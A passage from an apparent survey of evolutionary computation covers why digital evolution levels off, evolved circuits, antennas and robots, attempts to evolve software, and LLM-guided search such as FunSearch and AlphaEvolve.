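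An arms race therefore produced more robust programs without an ever-widening range of strategies. Kumar and colleagues did not measure complexity, so their warriors may or may not have become more elaborate. Miconi cautions against assuming that they did, because the best answer to a complicated opponent is often a simple attack on its weak point, and competitors can also chase each other in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Making warriors face up to ten past winners instead of only the latest one reduced such cycles by 77%.

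### Why growth levels off

The most common explanation is that organisms exhaust a simple environment. Standish favours it for Tierra, which he contrasts with Avida, where complexity rose when Adami's group rewarded a series of calculations. The Z80 programs likewise developed further when researchers added niches. These results are fairly strong evidence that a richer environment helps, but weaker evidence that it is enough. In Core War, behaviour converged even though every winner added something new to the environment. Miconi argues that constant change can even do harm, because a moderately complex design may lose its advantage before it can lead to anything better.

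A limited encoding clearly held back the 32-byte Z80 programs. Tierra's programs had room to grow, so length did not limit them. The problem there may be that few of the more complex organisms the language can express lie within a mutation or two of one that works. Miconi includes this in his conditions for sustained growth. Complex designs must exist in the search space, the search must not cap their complexity, and from the population's current position, steps to successful designs at least as complex as the current ones must outnumber steps to designs that would drive the current ones out. The last condition can fail at any time, for example when a very efficient simple parasite appears.

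Some biologists would look for major transitions, in which independent units combine into a larger one, as cells did when they formed bodies. Each transition gives evolution new parts to work with. Ray's team tried to produce one in a version of Tierra that ran across a network of computers. They got programs to persist in a many-celled state, but complexity did not grow. In DISHTINY, the researchers supplied a way to form groups and rewarded group formation, but the number of essential instructions still peaked at 48. Neither attempt is strong evidence against the idea, because transitions in nature followed one another without anyone arranging them.

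Lack of computing power is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a defender can always ask for a longer run. The most useful evidence comes from Geb. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) varied the size of the world, which limits the population, and the number of neurons an agent could have. When he raised only one of these limits, the complexity of the most complex agent levelled off. When he raised both, it kept growing as far as he could test, with the longest runs taking years. But complexity grew only with the logarithm of the limits. If making both limits ten times larger adds a certain amount of complexity, adding the same amount again requires making them a hundred times larger than at the start.

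## Evolved circuits, antennas and robots

Researchers have evolved working circuits, antennas and robots since the 1990s. Engineers who use evolutionary search need one design that works once built, rather than complexity that keeps growing. This is a harder test in one respect, because the design has to work outside the simulator that scored it.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The best-known evolved circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users rewire by loading a new file of settings. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) required the circuit to distinguish square waves of 1 and 10 kHz by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock or an external filter, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell of the chip responds within 5 nanoseconds,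 whereas one cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds, and many people thought the task impossible.

Thompson used a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip. Each cell has 18 binary settings, which determine its inputs, its logical function and the signals it passes to its four neighbours. He encoded each circuit as its 1,800 bits in order and started with a population of 50 random strings.

The evaluator loaded each string onto the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An integrator, a circuit that adds up voltage over time, gave a reading *i* for each burst. The score was

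fitness = (1/10) × |*k*₁ Σ *i*(1 kHz) − *k*₂ Σ *i*(10 kHz)|,

which rewards any difference between the average outputs for the two tones. Thompson set the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂, which are nearly equal, so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects gave such wires a positive score, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier attempts had also failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Thompson therefore had to supply a graded score as well as a goal.

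The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes had disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks and 250,000 tests of five seconds each.

Thompson looked for the working parts by holding constant the outputs of as many cells as he could without harming the circuit's performance. Only 32 cells had to remain active. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. One cell's function output was not connected to anything, and holding it constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic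 coupling, but did not establish how.

The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range of temperatures that had occurred during the run, but became unreliable when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. He did not try a second chip in this experiment, but he moved the final population to another region of the same chip. The former best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After another 100 generations, performance was perfect again.

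This is strong evidence against the claim that the programmer must supply the solution. The chip determined the encoding, which had nothing to do with tones. The starting strings were random, and the circuit used interactions that conventional designers would have avoided.

### Repeating the experiment

Thompson's chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had a published settings format. Xilinx discontinued the series soon afterwards, and manufacturers kept the formats of later chips secret. Work of this kind almost stopped until engineers deciphered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

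Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve an oscillator, a simpler task than telling tones apart. They restricted the search to a small part of the 864 settings in each of 96 blocks. The best circuit reached the target frequency when scored, but its output later varied by as much as 100 Hz. When they loaded it onto three more chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the circuit recovered when the chip cooled.

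For comparison, Whitley and colleagues ran a hand-designed oscillator on four chips. It worked on all of them, though its frequency varied by about 6%. The evolved circuit's much greater sensitivity therefore came from its design as well as from differences between chips.

A year later, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving hardware by direct bitstream manipulation of a modern FPGA*, repeated the tone experiment itself on an iCE40 and obtained a working discriminator. They could also load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier attempts. Loading each circuit takes about 3.5 seconds in Whitley's set-up, so 250,000 circuits would take about ten days to load, not counting the time to test them.

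Other materials give similar results. *Evolution in Materio* reports a tone discriminator evolved in a physical material rather than a logic chip, although some attempts failed. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a network of transistors picked up radio waves from a nearby computer and used them in its output. Evolution on real hardware can exploit anything in the room that affects the score, including things that will be absent when the circuit is moved.

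### NASA's evolved antenna

In March 2006, NASA launched three small satellites with evolved antennas for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes two evolutionary algorithms with different encodings. One encoded an antenna as a short program for growing it. A "forward" command added a piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and a "rotate" command changed the direction of the next piece. The program could also branch. The program grew one arm, and the software completed the antenna by copying that arm three times at quarter turns.

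To evaluate each design, a standard simulator calculated the currents in the wire and the radio waves they would produce. The fitness function penalised designs that reflected power back to the transmitter or sent too weak a signal in the required directions. Engineers had supplied the physics, the symmetry and a language suited to bent wires, but they had not specified the shape.

The mission's contractor had designed a quadrifilar helix by hand, an antenna made of four wires wound in a spiral. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues built the best antenna from each algorithm and compared them with the helix. In the NASA team's later measurements, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of helices. The team also estimated that the first evolved prototype took three person-months, compared with five for the contractor's. These figures compare evolution with only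 one contractor's design, and another engineer might have done better.

During testing, NASA changed the satellites' orbit, so the antennas also had to work almost straight upwards. The old antennas had four identical arms, which cancel one another's signals in that direction. The engineers dropped the symmetry, adjusted the fitness function and evolved a single arm, with little change to the rest of the software. They had a new prototype within about four weeks. The search made the redesign fast, but people had worked out why the old antennas could not meet the new requirement.

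### Koza's analogue circuits

John Koza's group used genetic programming to evolve analogue circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages. Each run began with an "embryo" circuit, in which modifiable wires joined a power source to a load. The candidates were programs that edited the embryo, for example by replacing a wire with a capacitor or splitting it into two parallel branches. The circuit simulator SPICE then scored the result. The same editing commands could produce filters, amplifiers and many other circuits, so they contained much less information about any particular answer than the subroutines of Deutsch's robotics student did.

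Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria. It could, for instance, match or improve on a patented invention, equal a result that a scientific journal had accepted as new, or compete well against humans in a regulated contest. One evolved filter, which passed low frequencies and blocked high ones, had the ladder structure that George Campbell of AT&T patented in 1917. Koza's group later reproduced the functions of several circuits patented after 2000. In simulation, an evolved circuit that output the cube of its input voltage had about 59% of the average error of its patented counterpart.

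One advantage of the criteria is that people outside the field set the standard for each result. But matching a 1917 patent can count as well as beating a modern engineer, though it is much less impressive. The criteria also don't measure how much the researchers contributed. Koza addressed this separately with an "AI ratio", which compares what the automated system delivers with what people supply, but estimating it requires judgement.

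The runs used a lot of computing power for their time. Populations often contained hundreds of thousands of circuits. Most of the later results came from a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II processors running at 350 MHz, and the longest runs lasted four weeks. The cluster performed about 3 × 10¹⁶ processor cycles a day, the same as 100 cores at 3.5 GHz today.

Cheaper computing has advanced the field less than one might expect. In *SPECS*, Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues (2026) grow circuits from a single random component and report better and more reliable results than rival methods. Their test problems are circuits that calculate squares, cubes, square roots and cube roots, which Koza's group was already evolving in 1997. *SPECS* still describes choosing a circuit's layout automatically as a largely open problem.

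### Robots that left the simulator

In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack reported evolving robots' bodies and controllers together in simulation. The parts were bars, motors that lengthened or shortened a bar, and artificial neurons. The search started with no parts and scored each robot by how far it crawled. A 3D printer made the bodies of three successful designs, and people only had to insert the motors. One robot crawled almost exactly as far as predicted, but the other two covered less than half the predicted distance, partly because their limbs slipped on the real surface.

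More than two decades later, David Matthews and colleagues also designed walking robots from random starting shapes, in *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023). Their program took seconds on an ordinary computer, which they contrasted with evolutionary methods that needed days on a supercomputer. A robot they built from one of the designs could walk. Their simulator could calculate how each small change to the body would affect its speed, so the program made changes likely to help instead of varying the body blindly. The result suggests that random mutation is a very inefficient way to search when a designer can supply that information.

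### Why the designs stayed small

Haddow and Tyrrell (2011) concluded in their review, *Challenges of evolvable hardware*, that researchers were still solving problems of about the same size as 15 years earlier, and that the results seldom competed with conventional designs. Whitley and colleagues blame the loss of Thompson's chip for the decline of his line of work. That is plausible for circuits evolved directly on FPGAs, but circuits evolved in simulation also stayed small, and they did not depend on the chip.

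*CircuitsDNA* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evolved larger circuits: 8-bit multipliers, which contain a few hundred logic gates, for neural networks that tolerate small arithmetic errors. The search started from working multipliers.

| Evolved design | Size | What the search changed | Starting material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator | 32 working cells | The chip's own settings | Random settings |
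| ST5 antenna | A bent wire a few centimetres across | Commands for growing wire | Random growth programs |
| Koza's low-pass filter | A ladder of capacitors and coils | Commands for adding and connecting components | Random programs and a simple embryo |
| Lipson and Pollack's robots | A small frame with a few motors | Bars, motors and neurons | No parts |
| 8-bit multiplier | A few hundred gates | Gates and connections | A working multiplier |

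Larger designs usually need longer encodings. Thompson's whole chip has 4,096 cells, so encoding it at 18 bits per cell would take a string of nearly 74,000 bits. Even on OneMax, where every correct bit helps by itself, the (1+1) algorithm would need about 2.2 million trials for a string that long. At five seconds per trial, the search would take around 130 days, and a real circuit's fitness landscape is much harder to search. Growth programs like ST5's can describe a large structure briefly. But Miikkulainen and Forrest report that such indirect encodings often perform no better than direct ones, presumably because a small change to the program can alter the whole structure.

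Each evaluation also takes more work. A circuit evolved on one chip may depend on that chip, and one evolved in a simulator may depend on the simulator's errors. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues, 2026) similarly simulates every candidate in SPICE under 17 combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. The circuits classify iris flowers from four measurements, a small standard problem with 150 examples. Each run tests 131,072 candidates, so it needs more than two million simulated conditions. The best circuit correctly classified 28 of the 30 test flowers (93.3%) under normal conditions but averaged 85.9% over all 17. A language model proposed about one candidate in seven, which improved the median test score by 8.8%.

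Verification is another obstacle, because passing a sample of tests does not prove that a circuit always works. An 8-bit multiplier has 65,536 possible input pairs, which a computer can check one by one. A 16-bit multiplier has 4.3 billion, and a 32-bit one has 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Qi and colleagues instead use a program that tries to prove that the error never exceeds a set limit. It can often find a counterexample quickly, but proving that none exists can take much longer. With short time limits on the 8-bit circuits, fewer than 1% of checks ran out of time, but these included more than 80% of the candidates that eventually passed. Qi and colleagues send the candidates whose checks time out to separate processors for exhaustive checking while the search continues.

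Their multipliers were useful, but the gain depended on accepting errors. The best one reduced the product of area and power by 56% on a real neural-network workload, in a mode that allows a worst-case error of 12%. Two of the nine selected designs had a mode that had to be exactly right. Both were slightly larger than an ordinary multiplier, partly because they also contained circuitry for switching modes. All these figures come from chip-design software rather than manufactured chips.

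Human engineers manage large designs by dividing them into parts and limiting how the parts interact, so they can check each part separately. Thompson deliberately removed those limits, which allowed his circuit to do a great deal with 32 cells but also made it hard to explain and risky to use as a component of something larger. A search that kept the limits could build on verified parts, but it could not use the unusual effects that allowed his circuit to be so small.

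Some recent systems keep the restrictions and let language models edit hardware code, where a single line can stand for hundreds of gates. The language-model system AlphaEvolve has also proposed changes to a chip design as hardware code. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026) compiles and simulates each candidate and gives the model written feedback on failures. *CktEvo* (2026) applies the approach to whole collections of hardware files and checks the changes with a commercial verification tool. Editing code makes much larger designs accessible, but people have supplied the programming language, the compiler and the original design. *CktEvo* stops each run after 50 rounds or four hours. Its researchers think a human expert needs about four hours to find and fix one simple design violation.

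## Evolved programs and learning algorithms

Software looks like a better target for evolutionary search than hardware, because a computer can copy, change and test a program without building anything. On 1 April 2016 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, joked on social media that Google was laying off programmers because its future software would evolve by itself. A few journalists believed him and asked for interviews. He then looked for an explanation of why the joke wasn't true, found no definitive one, and wrote *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*

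### The one-hour test

Yampolskiy concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch and without human help. He counts software as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" means without starting from an existing version of the program, although the new code may call existing libraries.

He is less clear about human help. He says only that the human in the comparison should work alone, or in a team that spends an equivalent time, and doesn't say whether writing the fitness function counts as helping the search. If it does, no engineering project could pass, because somebody always has to specify what the program is for.

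The example he discusses most is *AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017). This system evolves programs in the same eight-instruction language on which BFF is based. To evolve a program that prints a phrase, the user gives each printed character 256 points minus the difference between its character code and the correct one. This makes the landscape even smoother than the weasel program's, because a nearly correct letter also earns points. The search still needed 5,700 generations to print "hi", and the winning program had random leftover code after the working part, including unmatched brackets.

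| Task | Generations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Print "hi" | 5,700 | 52 seconds |
| Print "I love all humans" | 6,057,200 | 10 hours |
| Reverse any string | 2,600 | 49 seconds |
| Add two numbers | 92,400 | 45 minutes |
| Extract the text inside quotation marks | 212,100 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| Continue the Fibonacci sequence up to 233 | 151,900 | 6 hours |

Yampolskiy suggests that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a reasonable title for this work. That title fits the programs that print greetings, but not every program in the table. The string-reversing program took fewer generations to evolve than the one that prints "hi", and it has to store an input of unknown length before it can print anything. The first of its 22 instructions adds 1 to a memory cell, and the second subtracts it again. Nobody wrote this small working algorithm, although an experienced programmer could probably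 write one in minutes.

Harder tasks also needed more human guidance. To evolve a program that chose among three replies, Becker and Gottschlich had to reward candidates for using more memory cells and penalise them for reusing the same print instruction. They say that more complex programs need more complex fitness functions.

Yampolskiy admits that singling out an unreviewed preprint may be unfair, but he considers the preprint typical. He cites a survey in which genetic programming researchers themselves complained about toy problems. He also cites *Why evolution is not a good paradigm for program induction* (Woodward and Bai, 2009), which reviewed the literature and found no evolved program with more than two nested loops. Some of his other evidence is weak, such as his argument that if digital evolution worked, schoolchildren would know the most complex digital organism ever evolved.

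### Does the failure count against Darwinian search?

Yampolskiy considers several explanations. He thinks it very unlikely that thousands of researchers all programmed the algorithm incorrectly. If their algorithms misrepresent evolution, he wants critics to supply better ones. He doubts that simulated environments are too simple, since self-modifying computer viruses already operate in an environment as complex as the internet. He would consider whether Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete only after ruling out the other explanations.

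The explanation he examines most closely is a lack of computing power. Neural networks also looked disappointing until about 2010, when more data and faster computers helped make them work. He quotes an estimate that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take at least 10³¹ calculations per second, whereas the fastest supercomputer of 2018 could do about 10¹⁷.

That estimate covers a billion years of animals with brains, so it doesn't explain why a search cannot produce an hour's worth of code. In his conclusion, Yampolskiy also gives a different reason, that working programs are too scattered for a search to reach them by gradual improvement. Earlier in the paper, he had objected that this explanation would imply that the accepted account of the origin of species is also wrong. Faster machines will eventually solve the problem if the obstacle is computing power, but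 they will make little difference if there is no gradual path to working programs.

He infers that "the Darwinian algorithm works in theory, but does not work in practice" for software. The record up to 2018 supports the narrower conclusion that searches failed with the encodings and fitness functions people had tried. He also says the same obstacle keeps complex artificial life and novel engineering designs from evolving, which is hard to reconcile with Avida's EQU programs and NASA's antenna.

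One objection is that fitness functions for software are hard to write. Wilkerson and Tauritz (2010), in *Outlining a Practitioner's Guide to Fitness Function Design*, describe this task as a frequent bottleneck for evolutionary algorithms in general. In the journal version of his article, Yampolskiy acknowledges that the fitness function for a complex product may be as complex as the product, but replies that human programmers and biological evolution succeed under the same constraint.

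The reply doesn't work. A programmer can tell that a half-finished program is on the right track even if it fails every test, but an evolutionary search needs a score that measures this progress. Biological evolution has no specification to meet. The failure to evolve an accounting package may therefore show mainly that nobody knows how to score a partly finished one.

Another objection is that computer code breaks more easily than DNA. In an online discussion of Yampolskiy's article, several readers argued that code is a poor analogy for genes, so failures with one reveal little about the other. Woodward and Bai had already argued that the brittleness of code creates a landscape that genetic programming could not cross. Brittleness is easier to test, because researchers can damage programs and see what happens.

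### Swapping parts of programs

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. In the tree for (*x* + 2) × *x*, the multiplication is at the root, with *x* + 2 on one branch and *x* on the other. Crossover picks a random branch in each of two parents and swaps them. If it swaps *x* + 2 in this tree with 3 × *x* in the tree for *x* − (3 × *x*), the children are (3 × *x*) × *x* and *x* − (*x* + 2). Mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one. Because trees tend to keep growing, researchers often limit their size. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), for example, allows a maximum depth of four.

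Every branch in this example produces a number, so the children always run, but they may not do anything useful. The branch 3 × *x* may have helped only because its parent program subtracted it from *x*. Woodward and Bai identify this loss of context as the main problem with crossover in code.

Ordinary software also works with text, lists and true-or-false values, and a branch that produces text cannot replace one that produces a number. PushGP, a widely used system, avoids this problem by keeping each type of data on its own stack. An instruction takes its inputs from the stacks and does nothing if any are missing, so any sequence of instructions is a valid program.

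In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published 29 problems for testing systems that evolve programs. The search receives examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and the evolved program must then produce correct outputs for new inputs. The problems became a standard test, and *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) found 89 papers that cited them. Solutions need loops or conditions, several types of data and simple data structures, but *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) puts the problems at the level of an average beginner programmer.

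Part of the progress on these problems came from selecting parents by their results on individual tests rather than by a total score, which doesn't show which tests a program passes. Lexicase selection goes through the tests in random order and keeps only the candidates that do best on each one in turn. A program that handles an unusual case can then become a parent even if it fails most other tests.

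Genetic programming solved many of the 29 problems, and in 2021 Helmuth and Peter Kelly published 25 harder ones. The new problems come from programming websites and university homework. They resemble small real-world tasks, according to *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models* (2023). *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis: No Clear Winners* (2025) compares PushGP with language models on these 25 problems.

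These benchmarks are much better evidence than "hi", because a program cannot pass by memorising one output. But success on beginners' exercises does not meet the one-hour test. The newer problems also come with unusually good data, a million random examples each. Somebody presumably needed a program that already solved the problem to produce that many correct outputs. A user who wants new software has no such program and would have to work out the examples some other way.

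### Changes that never reach the output

*Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2022) measures how easily evolved programs break. The programs were trees that calculate the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The trees could use addition, subtraction, multiplication, small whole numbers, the current position in the sequence, and a function that looks up a tree's own earlier answers.

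With that function, a tree of 11 nodes is enough, where each node is an operation, number or variable. Finding a solution still took a large search. Only 1.3% of runs with 2,000 trees succeeded within 50 generations, compared with about 47% of runs with 50,000 trees.

Langdon then let ten runs continue for 1,000 generations with no limit on tree size. The trees he selected at the end had between 771 and 131,159 nodes, and five of them reproduced the first 20 Fibonacci numbers exactly. He ran each tree repeatedly, replacing the value at one node with a random number each time. Across all 487,186 nodes and 20 test cases, 99.7% of the outputs stayed the same.

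The errors vanished because most operations discard information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so the inputs can't be recovered from the result. In a second version of the experiment, Langdon added 1 to each value. About a fifth of the errors he traced stopped at a multiplication by zero. The rest stopped at the look-up function, usually because it was returning a default value anyway. On average, an error's chance of surviving fell a hundredfold after only 14 to 23 levels.

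Langdon concludes that software in general is robust, but much of the robustness in this experiment comes from junk. In the correct tree with 771 nodes, a change could affect the output at 58 nodes (7.5%). In the correct tree with 53,305 nodes, a change could affect the output at about 17 nodes (0.03%). The larger tree therefore did not have a larger working part, much like the long programs that Standish examined in Tierra.

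Programs can also be robust without accumulating junk over a thousand generations. In *Deep Genetic Programming Trees are Robust*, Langdon generated random formulas with up to 750,000 additions and multiplications and found that changes deep inside them seldom affected the results, even with 1,501 test cases. Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues made successive random changes to three small Python programs and found that a single change often left the number of passed tests the same. Woodward had blamed brittle code in 2009, and his later work weakens that explanation.

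These results replace one difficulty with another, because selection cannot favor good changes over bad ones when neither affects the output, and the fitness landscape around a large program becomes nearly flat. Neutral changes can still be useful, as many of the steps that led to EQU in Avida were neutral, but a search that relies on them needs a later change that makes use of those already accumulated.

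### Improving code that people wrote

Genetic improvement starts from a human-written program and searches for a better version. Justyna Petke, a computer scientist at University College London, distinguishes it from automated program repair, which fixes bugs, and reports that both have had an impact in industry. A typical search deletes, copies or swaps lines of code, checks that the program still passes its tests, and measures its speed or energy use. In 2015 Langdon and Mark Harman reported making Bowtie2, a DNA-matching program with about 50,000 lines of code, 70 times faster on average.

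It does better than evolution from scratch mainly because it starts from an existing program. A 1,000-line program allows 1,000 single-line deletions and about a million ways to overwrite one line with a copy of another. If one of those edits fixes a bug or makes the program faster, a computer can find it. Similarly, in Chatterjee and colleagues' model, a search succeeds when it can repeatedly start a few mutations from its target.

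The existing program also makes the fitness function much easier to write. Engineers can run the original on any input and require the new version to give the same output. Speed gives a graded score, so a version that saves one percent of the running time beats its parent. Copied lines are more likely to work than random ones because they use the program's own variables and follow the programmer's habits.

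Genetic improvement is therefore useful, but it is poor evidence that evolution can build software. The original programmers created nearly all the organisation in a faster version of Bowtie2.

### Evolving a learning algorithm

Some researchers instead evolved machine-learning algorithms, the procedures by which a program learns from examples. A learning algorithm can be valuable even if it is short, and its fitness function is easy to write because the evaluator can measure accuracy after training.

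*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search at Google that started from empty programs. Each candidate program has three functions. Setup prepares the memory. Predict reads an example and produces an answer. Learn runs when the correct answer becomes available, and can change the memory. Each function is a list of basic mathematical instructions, such as multiplying two lists of numbers and storing the result. Mutation inserts or removes an instruction, changes one of its inputs, or rewrites a whole function at random. The search repeatedly takes a random sample of the population, mutates a copy of the best candidate in it, and discards the oldest candidate in the population.

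In one experiment, neural networks with random connection strengths labelled the training data. The search started from empty programs and rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent, a method that adjusts each connection in the direction that reduces the error. No single instruction implemented a neural network or gradient descent, so the search had to build both from arithmetic. It also found reasonable algorithms for distinguishing between pairs of categories in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

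The researchers also started some runs from an algorithm that people had designed, and the changes the search made depended on the task. When the algorithm was likely to memorise its examples, the search produced something like dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. When the algorithm had to learn quickly, the search made the algorithm's adjustments shrink as training went on.

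People had prepared the search space with some care. They divided learning into three functions, decided when each would run, and supplied the correct answers at the right moment. They included operations on vectors and matrices, which neural networks need, and chose tasks small enough that they could test very many candidates. These choices set the general form of a learning algorithm but didn't specify how it should learn.

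Selection also contributed much to the results. The researchers compared evolution with random sampling from the same space, and evolution's advantage grew as the tasks became harder. Deutsch's walking robot lacked this control.

### Random baselines in architecture search

The same control gave a very different result in neural architecture search, where a program designs the layout of a neural network. Researchers usually fix the overall plan and let the search connect a few standard operations inside a block that the network repeats many times. By 2019 they had published many search methods, including evolutionary ones, some of which used enormous amounts of computing.

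Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search for neural network layouts on two standard benchmarks, image classification and text prediction. Their simplest version sampled layouts at random and stopped training the unpromising ones early. It did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method that trains one neural network to propose others. A second version trained a single large network containing all the possible layouts and used it to compare random samples with little computation. It did better than the first and matched the best result of any search method on the text benchmark.

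People had evidently put so much knowledge into the search space that a random layout was already good. A published method could therefore produce an excellent network even if its search contributed almost nothing. ENAS is not an evolutionary algorithm, but the problem affects any method that searches the same space.

Li and Talwalkar also found that they could not exactly reproduce any of the recent methods they reviewed, because none of the released code included the random seeds. Most papers reported only the best network, apparently from a single run. Readers therefore could not tell how much of a result came from the method rather than from luck or the choice of which run to report.

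### The challenge since 2018

Yampolskiy ended by challenging the field to evolve non-trivial software from scratch and without human help, which he said was the only way to prove him wrong. Probably nobody has done so without language models. PushGP solves problems set for beginners and students, and the Z80 programs evolved by Cicala and colleagues were only 32 bytes long.

AutoML-Zero has the best claim. It seems to fail the one-hour test, because a programmer who already knows how neural networks learn could probably write the rediscovered algorithm in less than an hour. But the test measures how long a program takes to write with current knowledge, and researchers took decades to work out how to train neural networks. An evolved program could therefore fail the test and still contain an important discovery.

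Most later work no longer requires the search to start from scratch. In 2023 a Google team used a related search to find Lion, a rule for adjusting a neural network during training. The search began with AdamW, a human-designed rule, and the researchers simplified the result afterwards. The leading language models still use versions of the transformer, a human-designed network layout published in 2017.

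Programmers who want a computer to write software now use language models, and researchers often use random mutation as a baseline, as in *Mutation Without Variation*. *Genetic Programming with Local Scoring* (2022) had listed combining the two as future work, with a trained model proposing replacement code in place of random expressions. Yampolskiy instead thought that an AI with human-level general abilities might one day serve as the fitness function for genetic programming, and that software could then evolve.

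## Evolutionary search with language models

Yampolskiy imagined a capable AI doing the scoring in genetic programming. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used language models, which are trained on human text and code, to write the variations instead. An ordinary program still runs and scores each candidate.

A language model can replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one and rename the variables to match. Random mutation would need dozens of simultaneous edits to do the same, most of them useless or harmful on their own. The model can make the change in one step because it has learned from the many sorting routines that people have written. Its edits are therefore not blind variation, though they are still guesses and many fail.

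### FunSearch

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that Lehman and colleagues used a model trained on code as a mutation operator in Evolution through Large Models. Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and applied the same idea to open problems in mathematics.

In the cap set problem, the goal is to choose as many points as possible in a grid of many dimensions without any three lying in a line. People wrote a program that adds points one at a time and rejects any that would complete a line. The language model wrote only a short function that determines which point to try next, and each function's score was the number of points in the final set. High-scoring functions went back into the model's prompt as examples for the next attempt.

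FunSearch's functions were only 10 to 20 lines long, and each had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. The system used millions of samples from its language model, and larger models gave no benefit. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counted four mathematical problems where FunSearch had succeeded, compared with 13 for its successor, AlphaEvolve.

### AlphaEvolve step by step

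Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a five-stage loop. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language. It needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and a single evaluation can take hours on many machines.

1. **Archive.** The user provides a working program and marks the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. This program becomes the first entry in an archive of candidates.
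2. **Prompt.** AlphaEvolve picks one or more programs from the archive as parents and puts them into a prompt with the problem description and feedback on earlier attempts. The user can add reference documents. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises keeping these below 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), because longer material makes the edits worse.
3. **Edit.** A language model writes a change to the marked code. Google used two models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for better suggestions.
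4. **Evaluation.** The user's evaluator runs the new program and scores it, sometimes by several measures at once.
5. **Selection.** The best correct programs enter the archive, and the loop starts again.

If the archive kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. AlphaEvolve can divide the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program for each combination of traits such as length and complexity, so a short program doesn't have to outscore a long one to stay in the archive.

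*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes all this in ordinary evolutionary terms. Except for the variation operator, the loop is much the same as the one for five-bit strings.

### Mathematical results

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that uses 48 multiplications to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) whose entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case in 49.

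AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods numerically. Google supplied a minimal skeleton of that program, and AlphaEvolve improved it through 15 successive mutations, which changed how the search started, what it penalised and which settings it tried. These changes had to work together, so the search program shows some adaptive complexity. Anyone can check the final method by multiplying out its terms.

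AlphaEvolve also arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere without overlapping, a new record for that dimension. A short program can check the coordinates. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems and reports that it matched the best known result in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. The percentages are the company's own count, but outsiders can verify each published construction themselves.

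An improvement can still be very small. On one problem, known as the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

### What Google reports about its own systems

Outsiders cannot check Google's internal gains in this way. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The company also said that AlphaEvolve sped up a key routine in training its Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. This implies that the routine had taken up about a twentieth of the training time. The company reported a speed-up of up to 32.5% on another routine, which many language models use.

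A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) gave a longer list, including results from customers.

| Where people used AlphaEvolve | Reported result |
|---|---|
| A model that corrects DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| A neural network for planning electricity grids | Workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | Errors 10 times lower than with conventional optimisation |
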